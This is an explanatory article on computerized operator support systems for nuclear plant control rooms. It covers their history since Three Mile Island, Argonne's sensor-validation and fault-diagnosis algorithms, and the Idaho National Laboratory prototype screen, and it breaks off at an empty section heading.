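# Computerized operator support systems in nuclear plants: advice that leaves judgement and control with the operator

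## What does a control-room crew do when something goes wrong, and what is a support system meant to add?

A computerized operator support system (COSS), also called an operator advisory system, is software for the control room of a nuclear power plant. It detects faults in the plant's equipment, works out their probable cause and recommends a written procedure for dealing with them. The operators decide whether to take the advice, and they start any action on the plant themselves.

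Groups in the United States, Germany and Norway have worked on computerized operator support since about 1980. The most detailed case is a prototype that Idaho National Laboratory built between 2013 and 2017 with fault-diagnosis software from Argonne National Laboratory. Both are US Department of Energy laboratories. Licensed crews tried the prototype in a simulator. At the project's end, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) noted in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* that no operating plant had yet adopted the concept.

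### The crew and the automatic systems around it

Engineers designed today's older American plants before modern digital control systems existed. In a control room of that generation, each gauge has its own wire to one sensor, and each switch works one pump or valve. Switches sit within arm's reach, gauges above them near eye level, and alarm lights along the top. An alarm comes on when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit, called its setpoint. No instrument combines the readings of others, so the operators do that in their heads. Büttner (1985), in *Advanced computerized operator support systems in the FRG*, counted about 12,000 on-off indications and 1,400 recorders in the control room and local control stations of a then-modern German plant. Utilities have been replacing the old boards gradually, typically one system or board per refueling outage, so screens now sit among the gauges.

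A supervisor directs the crew and monitors the plant as a whole, while reactor operators work the control boards and each look after particular systems. Many plants use three-way communication, in which the supervisor gives an instruction, the operator repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. Under US federal regulations, an operator is licensed to manipulate a facility's controls, and a senior operator is also licensed to direct the people who do so.

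German crews of the 1980s had at least a shift leader, two reactor operators, two electricians and two mechanics. Büttner wrote that in practice there were three or four reactor operators, because paperwork and equipment tests took up so much of the shift. In an accident, the crew also had to check whether anyone was in danger, arrange first aid or rescue, call in the emergency service and keep the log.

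Much of the plant runs automatically. The plant control system continually makes small adjustments to valves and pumps to keep pressures, levels and temperatures where they should be. The plant protection system shuts down the reactor or starts safety equipment when a measured value crosses a limit. Its designers set the limits conservatively because it has to respond in time to events that develop too fast for anyone to diagnose.

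That leaves people to handle upsets that *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes as more frequent and less harmful than those the protection system handles. For example, a pump may stop or a pipe may leak slowly. Given time, operators can often find the cause and start another pump or close off the leak, and the plant keeps producing power. If they run out of time, a measurement reaches its protection setpoint and the reactor trips, meaning that it shuts down rapidly. A trip puts the plant in a safe and known condition, but the plant can lose over $1 million in revenue for each day of shutdown, according to *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020).

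A German design rule made automatic protection responsible for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so that the operators could spend that time working out what had happened. They could still act manually, but did not need to.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

When something goes wrong, the crew follows written procedures, and which ones they use depends on how far the problem has progressed. An alarm procedure lists what to check when a particular alarm sounds. Abnormal operating procedures cover upsets that have not become emergencies. The crew turns to the emergency operating procedures after a reactor trip, or when something threatens a basic safety function such as cooling the core.

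Abnormal procedures are symptom-based. Each has entry conditions, such as an alarm, an equipment fault or a reading that drifts in one direction, and the operators have to find the procedure whose conditions match what they see. They then follow its steps toward a diagnosis and the actions that go with it. A common layout has two columns, with the preferred action on the left and, on the right, what to do if the plant does not respond as it should.

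The advantage is that a crew can act before it knows exactly what has broken. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a leak in the reactor coolant system. High humidity and a high sump level inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, show that coolant is escaping there. The operators may never learn which pipe or valve is responsible, but they can still deal with the leak because the procedure's actions work wherever in the containment it is.

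The crew must pick the right procedure, which requires a correct understanding of the plant. Operators also have to fill gaps in the procedure, for instance by estimating the size of a leak from how far a tank's level has fallen below normal. To guard against mistakes, they hold briefings, call time-outs, repeat instructions back and check one another's work. Thomas and colleagues consider these practices necessary and very helpful, but note that they slow the response and add to the mental workload while the upset continues.

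### Six steps, and what software could contribute

The Idaho designers broke a crew's response to a fault into six steps. The table shows what operators do at each step and what the designers wanted software to add. The right-hand column lists design aims, not test results.

| Step | What operators do now | What a support system would add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice an alarm, an equipment fault or a drifting reading | Find a deviation while it is still hidden in the signal's noise, before any alarm |
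| Validation | Compare related readings to judge whether the fault is real or a sensor has failed | Calculate whether the sensor is reading correctly |
| Diagnosis | Match the symptoms to a procedure and follow its diagnostic steps | Compare validated readings with a model of the plant to locate the fault |
| Mitigation | Correct or isolate the fault | Look for a remedy short of a reactor trip and display the procedure for it |
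| Monitoring | Watch the symptoms to see whether the action worked | Report whether readings are heading back toward normal |
| Recovery | Return the plant to its earlier condition | Point to the recovery procedure and compute figures it needs, such as the volume of water lost |

A support system would make the largest difference early on. At present, a crew typically starts work after a reading has crossed an alarm threshold, then uses the procedures to find the root cause. Ulrich and colleagues argue that software that detects and diagnoses the fault before the alarm would let operators prevent trouble instead of reacting to it. It would also shorten the procedure, since the crew would need the diagnostic steps only to verify the cause the system had proposed. This would save time, but it would also give the crew fewer chances to discover that the proposed cause is wrong.

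Validating sensor readings is the least visible of the six steps. Thomas and colleagues describe current practice as ad hoc and time-consuming, with operators scanning thousands of readings and comparing them with their mental model of how the plant behaves. A crew that trusts a faulty sensor may take the wrong action on a plant that is working normally.

The 2013 report is less clear-cut about mitigation than the table above. In its own version, the support system either displays the procedure or directly runs the relevant parts of it as a script. Shortly afterwards, the report rules out any action on the plant that an operator has not commanded. Read together, these passages allow a computer to carry out a sequence of steps once an operator has started it.

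### How it differs from other control-room software

Thomas and colleagues define an operator support system as one that monitors the plant for abnormal conditions, diagnoses faults, predicts where the plant is heading, proposes remedies and helps the operator choose among them. They also say that its reasoning must be transparent and familiar to the operators and that, unlike an automatic controller, it must run slowly enough for them to take part. A comparable system on airliners, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, recommends a climb or a descent when another aircraft comes too close, and the pilot can decline.

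In its simplest form, an alarm system compares one measurement with one setpoint, and the operators have to work out the cause. One failure can set off a flood of alarms that obscures the original fault. Digital alarm systems can group related alarms and suppress those that do not apply to the plant's current state, but even a short list of alarms does not include a recommended action.

A digital control system replaces gauges and switches with screens and soft controls, the on-screen buttons that operate equipment. It can run a whole startup sequence from a single command. In *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2014) looked at one installed on a chemical and volume control system, which adjusts the amount and chemistry of the reactor coolant. They found that it improved the operators' control of the equipment but gave no explicit help in diagnosing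 an upset.

The Idaho group has not been entirely consistent about this boundary. In 2013 it insisted that a support system is not an extension of the control system, but in 2017 it called one "an enhanced DCS", a distributed (digital) control system. The two descriptions are compatible if "enhanced" refers to the screens through which operators control the plant and the software never commands equipment without an operator's instruction.

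Computer-based procedures put the written instructions on a screen, sometimes with live readings and controls inside the steps. Nuclear plants have used them. Modern Power Systems reported that the Swiss regulator approved one such system, Compro, for the main control room at the Beznau plant in 2000. In the Idaho design, computer-based procedures are one component, and the diagnosis determines which procedure the operator sees first.

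The prototype support system most closely resembles an autonomous controller. In their 2017 report, Ulrich and colleagues compare it with expert control systems, which diagnose a fault, look up a response in stored rules and apply it. The prototype diagnoses the fault and looks up a response in much the same way, but then waits for the operator to decide whether the diagnosis is right and whether to carry out the procedure. Even with better software, it would become an autonomous controller only if its diagnosis were connected directly to the valves.

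### From Three Mile Island to the Idaho prototype

Interest in helping operators diagnose faults grew sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the most severe in the history of American nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit, stopped. Pressure in the circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within 11 seconds, according to Hanna and colleagues. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

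The operators believed that the valve had closed. A status light on the board seemed to confirm this, but it showed only that the electromagnet working the valve had lost power. About two minutes in, emergency pumps began injecting water. The level was rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the circuit, and the crew had learned in training not to let it fill completely, so they cut back the injection before five minutes had passed. But the level was high because steam was forming in the core. Nobody noticed an alarm for high water in the containment sump, which pointed to a leak. The crew shut a second valve and stopped the loss of coolant after about 142 minutes, and the core partly melted.

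Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their account focuses on human error; equipment failures, design problems and lack of training also contributed. The crew knew at once that something was wrong, but made mistakes at two of the six steps, validation and diagnosis.

The first remedy was the safety parameter display system, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved for all nuclear plants in November 1980 so that operators in an emergency could quickly and reliably judge the plant's safety status. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept*, a paper from within the NRC, describes the display as a "detection aid". NRC review criteria from 1984 required a concise, continuous display of the variables behind critical safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and cooling the core. By 1988 the agency's auditors had found that about 70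 percent of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed one or more basic requirements, according to *Safety parameter display systems*, though they found no serious safety concerns.

In 1982 the Electric Power Research Institute, with Westinghouse and other partners, published a feasibility study for a more ambitious system, the Disturbance Analysis and Surveillance System. Thomas and colleagues count 14 functions in it, including checking instruments, finding the cause of a disturbance, predicting how it would spread and determining the best corrective action. The plan included most of what the Idaho design would contain three decades later.

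The NRC considered whether to require plants to install such systems. Its staff assumed that the systems would cut operator errors by 2 percent, that crews would respond to four in five of the slower upsets, and that a quarter of those responses would avert a shutdown. Under these assumptions, 134 plants would spend about $360 million over their remaining lives and save about $870 million in replacement power. According to the NRC's record of the issue, the staff decided against a requirement in 1988 because saving utilities money did not justify one, and the safety benefit was too uncertain without more research into how the systems would affect operator performance.

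In West Germany, Büttner described a group of systems that were being developed, tested or commissioned. One of them, STAR, was meant to find the prime cause of a disturbance early by comparing live plant data with models of how disturbances unfold. It would suggest a recovery action only where one was unambiguous. Büttner's rule was that the systems "should not give orders to the operators but should advise them."

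Accounts of what became of the German work differ. The Idaho group said in 2013 that it had no information on test results or later use, while Ulrich and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a German plant's system was "never implemented". Büttner reports a first STAR pilot at the Grafenrheinfeld plant and a second at Biblis, so the work went beyond design, even if it was not used later.

By 1994 developers had enough experience for the International Atomic Energy Agency to distill it into a 43-page guide, *Development and Implementation of Computerized Operator Support Systems in Nuclear Installations* (1994), with chapters on operational requirements, design, verification and licensing. In the United States, though, progress had slowed. Thomas and colleagues write that this was apparently because the industry concentrated on control-room protocols and on barriers that keep an error from turning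 into an event, while the computers of the time were barely adequate for a capable support system. Utilities also spent money on reliable and redundant equipment to make upsets rarer. Progress may also have slowed because no regulator was making plants buy the technology, a reason that the NRC's 1988 decision suggests but Thomas and colleagues do not mention.

Thomas and colleagues in Idaho think that the emphasis on human performance has reached its limits. In 2010 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, issued a report on recent lapses, including crews that failed to cross-check critical indicators and shift managers who were distracted by other control-room activity. Its recommendations mostly restated existing expectations. Thomas and colleagues judge the industry's recent performance "at best, flat" and conclude that technology should take some of the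 load. They give no figures for the flat trend, and they were proposing a system of their own.

In 2012, the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program based in Norway, outlined an "Operator Assistant" that would run simulations alongside the plant, warn of drifting readings in normal operation, help diagnose disturbances and forecast the course of an accident. The same year, Idaho National Laboratory published a study of which operator responses to upsets might benefit from automation. The first version of the Idaho prototype followed in 2013. It covered only one part of the plant, the chemical and volume control system, which the designers chose partly because an existing diagnostic program had a model of it.

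## How does the system find a fault and work out its cause?

Diagnostic software uses the same flow, pressure, temperature and level readings as the crew, and the instruments that supply them may be wrong. The Idaho designers therefore planned to use two programs from Argonne: AFTR-MSET, which checks for failing sensors, and PRODIAG, later rewritten by Argonne as PRO-AID, which checks for failing equipment. In the 2013 prototype, Thomas and colleagues only simulated the links to these programs. By 2017, PRO-AID was diagnosing faults in real time on the full-scope simulator, a replica control room that runs on a model of the whole plant (Vilim, Thomas and Boring, 2017, *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilience*).

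### Checking the instruments

Nuclear plants commonly measure temperature with a resistance temperature detector, a thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. Years of heat, moisture and vibration can shift its reading or slow its response. A slow response is hard to notice because the detector still reads correctly whenever the temperature is steady. *Transient Multivariable Sensor Evaluation* (Vilim and Heifetz, 2015), the patent application for AFTR-MSET, cites NRC guidance under which a detector counts as defective once its time constant, a measure of how far it lags behind a change, roughly doubles.

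Argonne National Laboratory already had a sensor-checking program, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET). According to the laboratory, MSET estimates each signal from the others, using correlations learned from past readings, and then runs a statistical test on the difference between estimate and measurement. Vilim and Heifetz report that it has had more than $100 million in sales and outperformed two neural-network tools in a Department of Energy comparison. But they criticize it for matching readings against a library of healthy plant states. When the plant enters a state outside that library, MSET reports a sensor fault even if every sensor is working. Upsets take a plant into unfamiliar states, so false alarms become more likely when the crew most needs to trust its readings.

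AFTR-MSET, short for Algorithm for Transient Multivariable Sensor Estimation, replaces the library with a small set of patterns that it can scale and combine. Engineers first record readings from healthy sensors while plant conditions are changing. Physical laws link these readings. If the water entering a heat exchanger gets hotter, for instance, the outlet temperatures rise by a predictable amount after a predictable delay. The algorithm puts each moment's readings into a column, along with a few earlier ones to capture the delays. It then uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to extract the few patterns whose combinations reproduce all the columns to within the sensors' accuracy. If the remaining error is too large, it adds another earlier sample and tries again.

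Once it is monitoring the plant, the algorithm tries out guesses about which sensors have failed. For each guess it calculates:

p = BBᵀ(a − e)

d = ‖(a − e) − p‖

The column a holds the observed readings, and the column e holds the supposed errors for each guess, with a zero for every sensor assumed healthy in that guess. The columns of B are the learned patterns, and Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by BBᵀ gives p, the nearest set of readings that healthy instruments could have produced. The distance d measures the remaining mismatch, or residual. For each guess, the algorithm adjusts the non-zero entries of e to make d as small as possible. The guess with the smallest d identifies the failed sensors, and p supplies corrected values to use until someone can repair those sensors.

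Suppose, with invented numbers, that four thermometers on the same pipe read 300, 300, 300 and 304 degrees, and that training has produced a single pattern, in which all four rise and fall together. An ordinary least-squares fit would estimate 301 degrees for every thermometer, implying a small error in each. AFTR-MSET instead tests the possibility that only the fourth is wrong. Subtracting 4 degrees from its reading makes all four agree, and d falls to zero. Assuming that only the first is wrong leaves d at about 3.3. Assuming that both the first and the fourth are wrong would also bring d to zero, so the method selects the explanation that changes the fewest readings.

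The method assumes that fewer than half the sensors have failed. If healthy readings can vary in n independent ways, at least n + 1 good sensors must remain, because n patterns can be combined to match any n readings, right or wrong. The number of guesses about which sensors have failed also grows quickly, since 20 sensors form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios. Vilim and Heifetz expect only one or two sensors to fail at a time, so they would limit the search to those cases.

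The patterns also depend on effects being proportional to causes, which is true only near a given operating condition. To cover a wider range, the method groups the training data into clusters, each with its own patterns, and uses the cluster nearest to the current readings.

Vilim and Heifetz tested the algorithm on simulated data. In one case, four detectors on a pipe normally had a time constant of 3 seconds, and the researchers increased one detector's to 6 seconds. The algorithm identified the slow detector and reconstructed what it should have read. In another case, they added an oscillating error to one of four temperature readings around a heat exchanger. Using only current readings, the algorithm identified the faulty sensor but estimated the true temperature imprecisely. Adding one earlier sample of each inlet temperature improved the estimate. In a harder case, the algorithm had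 to extrapolate beyond its training data, which covered a fall in flow from 100 to 50 percent. The test continued down to 30 percent, and the algorithm still corrected a thermometer that read 2 degrees Celsius too high.

These results are encouraging, but the problems were easy. Each involved one component and one bad sensor, and the signals were very clean. In the heat-exchanger example with the slowest changes, the mismatch was on the order of 0.001 and came mostly from small departures from proportionality. False alarms were the reason for developing the method, but none of the examples includes a false-alarm rate.

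Training data are a harder problem. Vilim and Heifetz point out that MSET becomes more accurate with a longer history, but that a history longer than a sensor's working life may include readings taken after a sensor had failed. AFTR-MSET needs less history because it can generalize, but it must also be trained on good readings. If a thermometer already responds slowly during training, the algorithm learns that slowness as normal and has no basis for flagging it later.

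### Bad meter or leaking pipe?

The numbers on the screen can be identical whether a component fault has changed the plant or a sensor fault has changed only the reading. The two faults need completely different remedies.

For example, a section of pipe might have a flow meter at each end, both normally reading 10.0 kilograms of water per second (the numbers are again invented). If the outlet reading drops to 9.2 while the inlet reading stays at 10.0, either the pipe is leaking 0.8 kilograms per second or a meter is wrong. A sensor check that had learned its patterns from the intact pipe would find the same mismatch in both cases.

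The water level in the drain sump below the pipe can show whether the pipe is leaking or a meter is wrong. A leak of 0.8 kilograms per second would add 48 kilograms to the sump every minute. If the sump is filling at that rate, the leak accounts for the missing water and the meters are right. If the level is steady and the water has nowhere else to go, one of the meters is wrong, and it would take another reading to tell which.

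Thomas and colleagues write that the sensor check ensures that the software does not mistake a true but abnormal reading for a failed sensor. The pipe example suggests that this works only if another instrument's reading supports the abnormal one. If the plant has no such instrument, better software cannot make up for it.

### From trends to a component

If the sump is filling, the software has to work out from the readings which piece of equipment is at fault. PRODIAG's method for doing this dates from the early 1990s, when expert systems often ran on "if … then" rules that specialists supplied from experience. Reifman and Wei (1993), in *System Diagnostics Using Qualitative Analysis and Component Functional Classification*, the patent behind PRODIAG, objected that nobody could check whether such a set of rules was complete, because nobody can foresee every situation in a plant. They started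 instead from the laws of conservation of mass, energy and momentum.

The program stores three kinds of knowledge. The first is a set of physical rules for inferring gains or losses of mass, energy or momentum in a given section of the plant from changes in temperature, pressure and flow. The second classifies types of component by what they add or remove. For example, a pump is a source of momentum and a heater a source of energy. The third is the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how the actual components connect.

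The system diagnoses a fault using the physical rules, then the classification, then the diagram. Suppose the flow in a line drops with no sign of lost water or heat. The system uses the physical rules to infer a momentum imbalance. It then uses the classification to narrow the possible causes to components that affect momentum, such as pumps and valves. The candidates are the ones that the diagram shows on that line.

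PRODIAG does not need a list of faults in advance because it looks for a function that a component is no longer performing properly. Thomas and colleagues note that a plant's equipment can fail in hundreds or thousands of ways, but there are only a few types of component, and each has basically one function. PRODIAG can therefore identify a pump that has failed in a way nobody anticipated, but only if the failure disturbs temperatures, pressures or flows.

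Moving PRODIAG to another plant means replacing only the diagram, since the physical rules and the classification stay the same. The plant's engineers do not have to supply heat-transfer coefficients or friction factors, because the program mostly uses trends. It labels each reading as rising, falling or steady and works out the consequences from those labels. For example, it does not need an exact temperature to conclude that when water warms at constant pressure, its density falls, so a fixed volume holds less of it.

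Reasoning with trends ignores the size of each change, which sometimes matters. If steam in a fixed volume gets hotter while its pressure rises, the higher temperature tends to reduce the mass of steam and the higher pressure tends to increase it. The trends alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger. Reifman and Wei could give a general answer for liquid water, because temperature dominates unless the relative change in pressure is about a hundred times as large. For steam, they had to calculate with actual values.

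Argonne later modernized the program. *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Vilim, Thomas and Boring, 2014), an earlier progress report with the same title, described the plan as essentially a rewrite that would make the reasoning software easier to maintain and extend. The current version, PRO-AID, is more quantitative. According to Argonne National Laboratory, it builds a physical model from the piping diagram and a library of component types, and calculates values that no instrument measures. It then applies a statistical test that allows for errors in both the model and the sensors, and ranks the possible faults by probability. If it diagnoses a failed sensor, it drops that sensor and recalculates.

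PRO-AID stands for Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis. Its model does have parameters, since Argonne advertises that PRO-AID calibrates them automatically during operation, but plant engineers do not have to supply them. The software gets them from plant data, so it again matters whether the plant was healthy when it produced the data.

### How often the diagnosis was right

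The original PRODIAG has the best success rate on record. The validation paper *PRODIAG* (1999) describes a blind test that Argonne ran on data from the operator-training simulator of the Braidwood plant in Illinois. The test used 39 simulated upsets of 20 types in the chemical and volume control system. The program correctly identified 37 of them, or 95 percent, within the first 40 seconds.

That is fast enough to be useful to a crew. But according to the paper, the 37 identifications were correct "with varying precision". An answer could count as correct without singling out one component, so the 95 percent figure (37 of 39 cases) may overstate how often operators would have known which valve to close.

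*Development and Testing of Fault-Diagnosis Algorithms for Reactor Plant Systems*, a 2016 Argonne conference paper, describes later tests that examined precision more closely. They covered 20 faults in the same kind of system, this time in a one-dimensional computer model. The researchers varied the severity of the faults and the number and accuracy of the sensors available to the program. They concluded that the program identified trends and returned an accurate diagnosis as intended.

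Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnosis of Fast-Acting Faults* shows that "accurate" diagnoses can differ in how precisely they locate a fault. The 20 faults came from plants' safety analysis reports, and Argonne graded the diagnoses as complete, semi-complete or incomplete. A complete diagnosis names only the faulty component. When a reactor coolant pump seal failed, for instance, the program had the pressure across the seal and the temperatures on both sides of it, and named only the seal. A semi-complete diagnosis includes the right answer but may highlight a whole region around it, which Argonne concedes could distract an operator.

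Argonne's example of a failed flow-control valve shows how a single sensor can affect a diagnosis. The valve was followed by a filter, and there were pressure sensors at the valve's inlet and on both sides of the filter. With all three sensors, the program identified the valve as the fault. When the researchers removed the sensor between the valve and the filter, the program could highlight only a larger part of the loop. Argonne classes this second diagnosis as incomplete, but says the reasoning was correct and the location was accurate for the information available. It also reports that adding sensors could make every incomplete diagnosis complete.

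These tests used faults from published safety analyses, so they are better evidence of how PRODIAG handles known failures than of how it handles unforeseen ones, which its method should in principle also cover. The simulations also began with the plant's normal state known to the program. The later evaluation of PRO-AID with operators, on the Idaho simulator, covered only two faults, a coolant leak outside the containment and a failed coolant-pump seal. That was enough to show that the connection worked, but far too few to estimate an error rate.

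### What happens with a real plant's instruments

In *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues tried a closely related Argonne method on data from an operating pressurized water reactor. They studied equipment health, and no operators acted on the results. The study covered part of the feedwater system, which heats water and pumps it to the steam generators.

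The researchers' software compares measured values with a physical model and checks which of the differences, called residuals, depart from zero. Each fault should disturb a particular combination of residuals. Where an instrument was missing, the researchers tried to calculate its value from the conservation laws, and they call such a value a virtual sensor. Faults take longer to detect through a virtual sensor than through a real instrument, because the calculated value includes the errors of every measurement used to produce it.

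Even with this help, much of the equipment was out of reach:

| Equipment | Relevant instruments | What the software could diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Two heaters nearest the steam generators | No meter for the feedwater flow through each heater, but the software could calculate it | Heater and sensor faults, though some looked identical |
| Two heaters further upstream | Feedwater flow and drain flow both missing, with no way to calculate them | Nothing |
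| Three drain pumps | Inlet pressure, outlet pressure and flow | That something was wrong, but not whether it was the pump or a sensor |
| Three main feed pumps | Discharge pressure and flow missing | Nothing |

For the two heaters nearest the steam generators, the researchers listed 19 possible faults, 8 in the heaters and 11 in their sensors. According to their table of symptoms, only 7 of the 19 have a unique combination of symptoms. For example, deposits in one heater produce the same symptoms as a fault in its steam-pressure sensor.

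The researchers also added artificial errors to real data. When they raised one heater's inlet temperature reading by 3 degrees Celsius, the software traced the error to that one sensor, because the heater beside it receives water at the same temperature and the two readings can be compared directly. When they added the same error to the outlet temperature reading, the software could only narrow the fault to that thermometer or one of two sensors on the heater's drain. The results differed because the two thermometers had different supporting instruments to check them against.

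Nguyen and colleagues' most telling result came from a problem that nobody had staged. They fitted their model to readings from a plant startup, between 40 and 100 percent power. Soon after the plant reached full power, both heaters were transferring less heat than the model predicted. The software gave two possible explanations, that both heaters had deteriorated or that the meter for the total feedwater flow was wrong. The plant operator, who had not told the researchers of any problem, confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally.

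The confirmation is evidence that the method can detect trouble in a working plant, but it does not establish the cause, which the researchers say was not immediately clear. They thought a meter fault unlikely, because the meter would have had to drift over 17 days and then settle. They suggested that deposits might have built up again after the chemical cleaning that the plant carries out before a shutdown. If so, the model may have been trained to treat unusually clean heaters as normal, and part of what it detected was their return to an ordinary condition.

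Simultaneous faults can also look like a single fault. In the heater example, two deteriorating heaters disturbed exactly the same residuals as one bad flow meter would have. A program that always chose the simplest explanation would have identified the meter as the cause. Nguyen and colleagues' software reported both possibilities, and people judged one more plausible based on how meters and deposits behave over time.

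More instruments would help with nearly all of these problems, but they cost money to install and maintain, and they can fail. Argonne has therefore worked with the utility Xcel Energy and the University of Michigan on finding the minimum set of sensors that can diagnose deterioration in a given system (Vilim, 2020, *Process-Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration*).

Until plants have those sensors, the system will sometimes give operators a region or a short list of candidates instead of a single component. If every candidate leads to the same procedure, the crew can start work without knowing which one is at fault, as it already does with a leak somewhere inside the containment. But if one candidate calls for isolating a pipe and another for ignoring a meter, someone has to find out more before acting.

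## How does a diagnosis become advice, and advice an action?

In the Idaho design, as Thomas and colleagues described it in 2013, the software finds the diagnosed fault in a table of validated responses, then follows a cross-reference from the response to a plant procedure, which opens on the operator's screen. The crew would use the same procedure if the support system were off, and the operator has to verify independently that it fits the situation. Some faults have no remedy that keeps the reactor running, so the crew has to trip it and turn to the emergency procedures.

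The recommender, the part of the system that states the diagnosis and proposes a procedure, does not devise its own remedies. It may explain in general terms what the crew needs to do, but the individual steps come from the procedure.

Argonne's diagnostic program doesn't need a list of faults in advance, but someone has to write every row of this table beforehand. Ulrich and colleagues (2017) thought that choosing a full set of sensors was fairly straightforward engineering, but that working out the right response to every possible fault could be challenging. In the 2015 version of the design, if a fault had no matching entry, the screen would describe it using a generic template and the operators would have to decide which procedure to use (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015).

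### Four parts on one screen

The prototype runs in Idaho's Human Systems Simulation Laboratory, a full-scope simulator where large touchscreens display images of the control boards. In 2013 the simulator modelled a 1,000-megawatt Westinghouse reactor of the 1980s. Two human factors psychologists, a software developer and a process control expert designed the prototype, voting on competing ideas. They limited it to a single display set into the board, because most plants would struggle to find room for even one.

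Sixteen small tiles, called trend alarms, run down the right-hand side of the screen. Each plots the recent history of one measurement, with its current value below and tick marks for its warning and alarm limits. A tile is gray while the value is normal, yellow once it crosses the warning limit and red once it crosses the alarm limit. If several sensors measure the same thing and their readings begin to diverge, a blue band widens around the line. The tiles stay visible whatever else is on the screen, so an operator who is busy with a procedure can still see a new alarm.

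The large window in the middle can show a piping diagram of the chemical and volume control system, with its valves, pumps and tanks. Touching a component opens a small menu with more detailed readings and, if the component is controllable, buttons to operate it.

The same window can show a computer-based procedure. The designers kept the two-column layout of the paper version, but put the relevant plant reading beneath the current step and added buttons for acting on it or moving to the next one. Boxes fill in as the operator completes steps. The reading under a completed step stays frozen, which leaves a record of what the operator saw at the time. Operators can jump back to an earlier step, though this clears the boxes after it. When one procedure refers to another, the second opens in its own tab, and a button at the end leads back to the right place in the first.

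The recommender occupies a strip along the top of the screen. It is blank in normal operation. When a fault occurs, one side of the strip shows a warning, and the other shows the progress of the diagnosis and then the proposed response. If several faults occur at once, the one that matters most for safety appears first.

Most of the screen is gray so that colors stand out. The designers reserved a yellow-green for the recommender's messages and the parts of the piping diagram they refer to. Lew, Boring and colleagues (2014), in *The Initial Development of a Computerized Operator Support System*, explain that they chose it because it is conspicuous, differs from the yellow used for warnings and is rare in process control displays, where ordinary green already has several meanings. A green circle in the top left corner pulses while the software is running and freezes if the software stops.

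### A leaking demineralizer

Thomas and colleagues wrote two demonstrations for this screen, and neither tests the diagnosis. Someone triggers a fault from the simulator's instructor station, and the 2013 prototype receives that fault's identity directly. It then displays the kind of messages that would follow from a working program's diagnosis. The rest is more realistic, since the simulator calculates how the plant responds and the on-screen buttons operate the simulated equipment.

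The first demonstration is a leak in the chemical and volume control system. This system continually draws some coolant from the reactor circuit, a flow known as letdown. The coolant passes through demineralizers, which remove impurities, and collects in the volume control tank. Charging pumps then return it to the reactor circuit. In the demonstration, a flange on the inlet side of the working demineralizer starts to leak. Water escapes faster than the plant can top up the tank, and the tank level falls.

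The line on the tank-level tile starts to fall, but the tile is still gray because the level has not reached its warning limit. The recommender's strip turns yellow-green and displays a warning of an unidentified loss of coolant.

A countdown beside the warning, which the designers call a "shot clock", as in basketball, shows the predicted time until the fault reaches a setpoint at which the reactor must trip or some other safety action must start. A pop-up note names the event that will occur at zero. The countdown is meant to help operators decide whether they have time to investigate further and try a measured remedy, or whether to take a more drastic but quicker action.

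Meanwhile, a progress bar shows that the software is still checking the sensors and looking for the cause. Thomas and colleagues advise operators to wait for it to finish, because anything on the screen may change until then. The countdown continues while they wait, which matters little if the diagnosis takes seconds and the trip is many minutes away. In a faster event, operators would have to decide how long to wait for advice, and the progress bar would be little help in deciding.

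When the bar disappears, the strip reads "Identified 99.9% probability of leak in Demineralizer Loop." The piping diagram now highlights the demineralizer loop and the volume control tank, and a label on the tank gives the rate of loss as 223 gallons (about 840 liters) per minute. The highlighting covers the whole loop without identifying the flange. That is precise enough for the operators, because they can bypass the whole loop and leave others to find the leaking part.

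The 99.9 percent figure was scripted for the demonstration, so it is not evidence of how accurate a diagnosis would be. According to the 2015 report by Ulrich and colleagues, a real percentage would alert operators when the software might be beyond its abilities and they should be cautious and shut down the plant. That would work only if the percentages were reliable, meaning that diagnoses rated at 99.9 percent were wrong about once in a thousand times.

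Below the diagnosis, the recommender proposes AOP-016, the abnormal operating procedure for excessive leakage of reactor coolant. A "Show Me" button next to each message opens the piping diagram or the procedure. If more than one response were possible, the recommender would list them in order of priority, with the one that best protects the plant first. An operator who disagrees can press "Disregard" to turn off the warning, then choose another procedure by hand. A reset button restarts the software. If the same trend continues, the same warning should return, so operators can use the button to check whether the software has malfunctioned.

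The first page of AOP-016 states the procedure's purpose and entry conditions. It also shows the diagnosis in a white box, so the operator can still see why the procedure is open if a second fault replaces the message at the top of the screen.

The first step is to check whether the residual heat removal system is in operation. The reading beneath the step shows that it is not, so the active button is the one in the right-hand column, which takes the operator straight to step 3. Because step 2 does not apply, its boxes stay empty and its text changes to italics so that nobody mistakes it for a completed step.

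At step 3, the crew turns to another procedure, PEP-110, to establish the plant's emergency status. The designers left all of PEP-110 out of the demonstration except the last step, which leads back to AOP-016. A real crew would have to work through it with the countdown running, so the demonstration doesn't show how much time they would have left when they reached the valves.

Step 4 isolates the leak. The operator first turns valve ICS-50, which sends the letdown flow directly to the volume control tank instead of through the demineralizers. Closing valve ICS-98 then completes the isolation.

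The software keeps monitoring the tank. When the level stops falling, the recommender displays a message that the system is stable. But the tank is still below its normal range, so the recommender also offers a recovery procedure, OP-107.03, for refilling it. The operator can accept this or choose something else. The general design also includes a list of every reading that the event disturbed, with its value before the fault, its current value and its target.

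### Why the crew would otherwise have tripped the reactor

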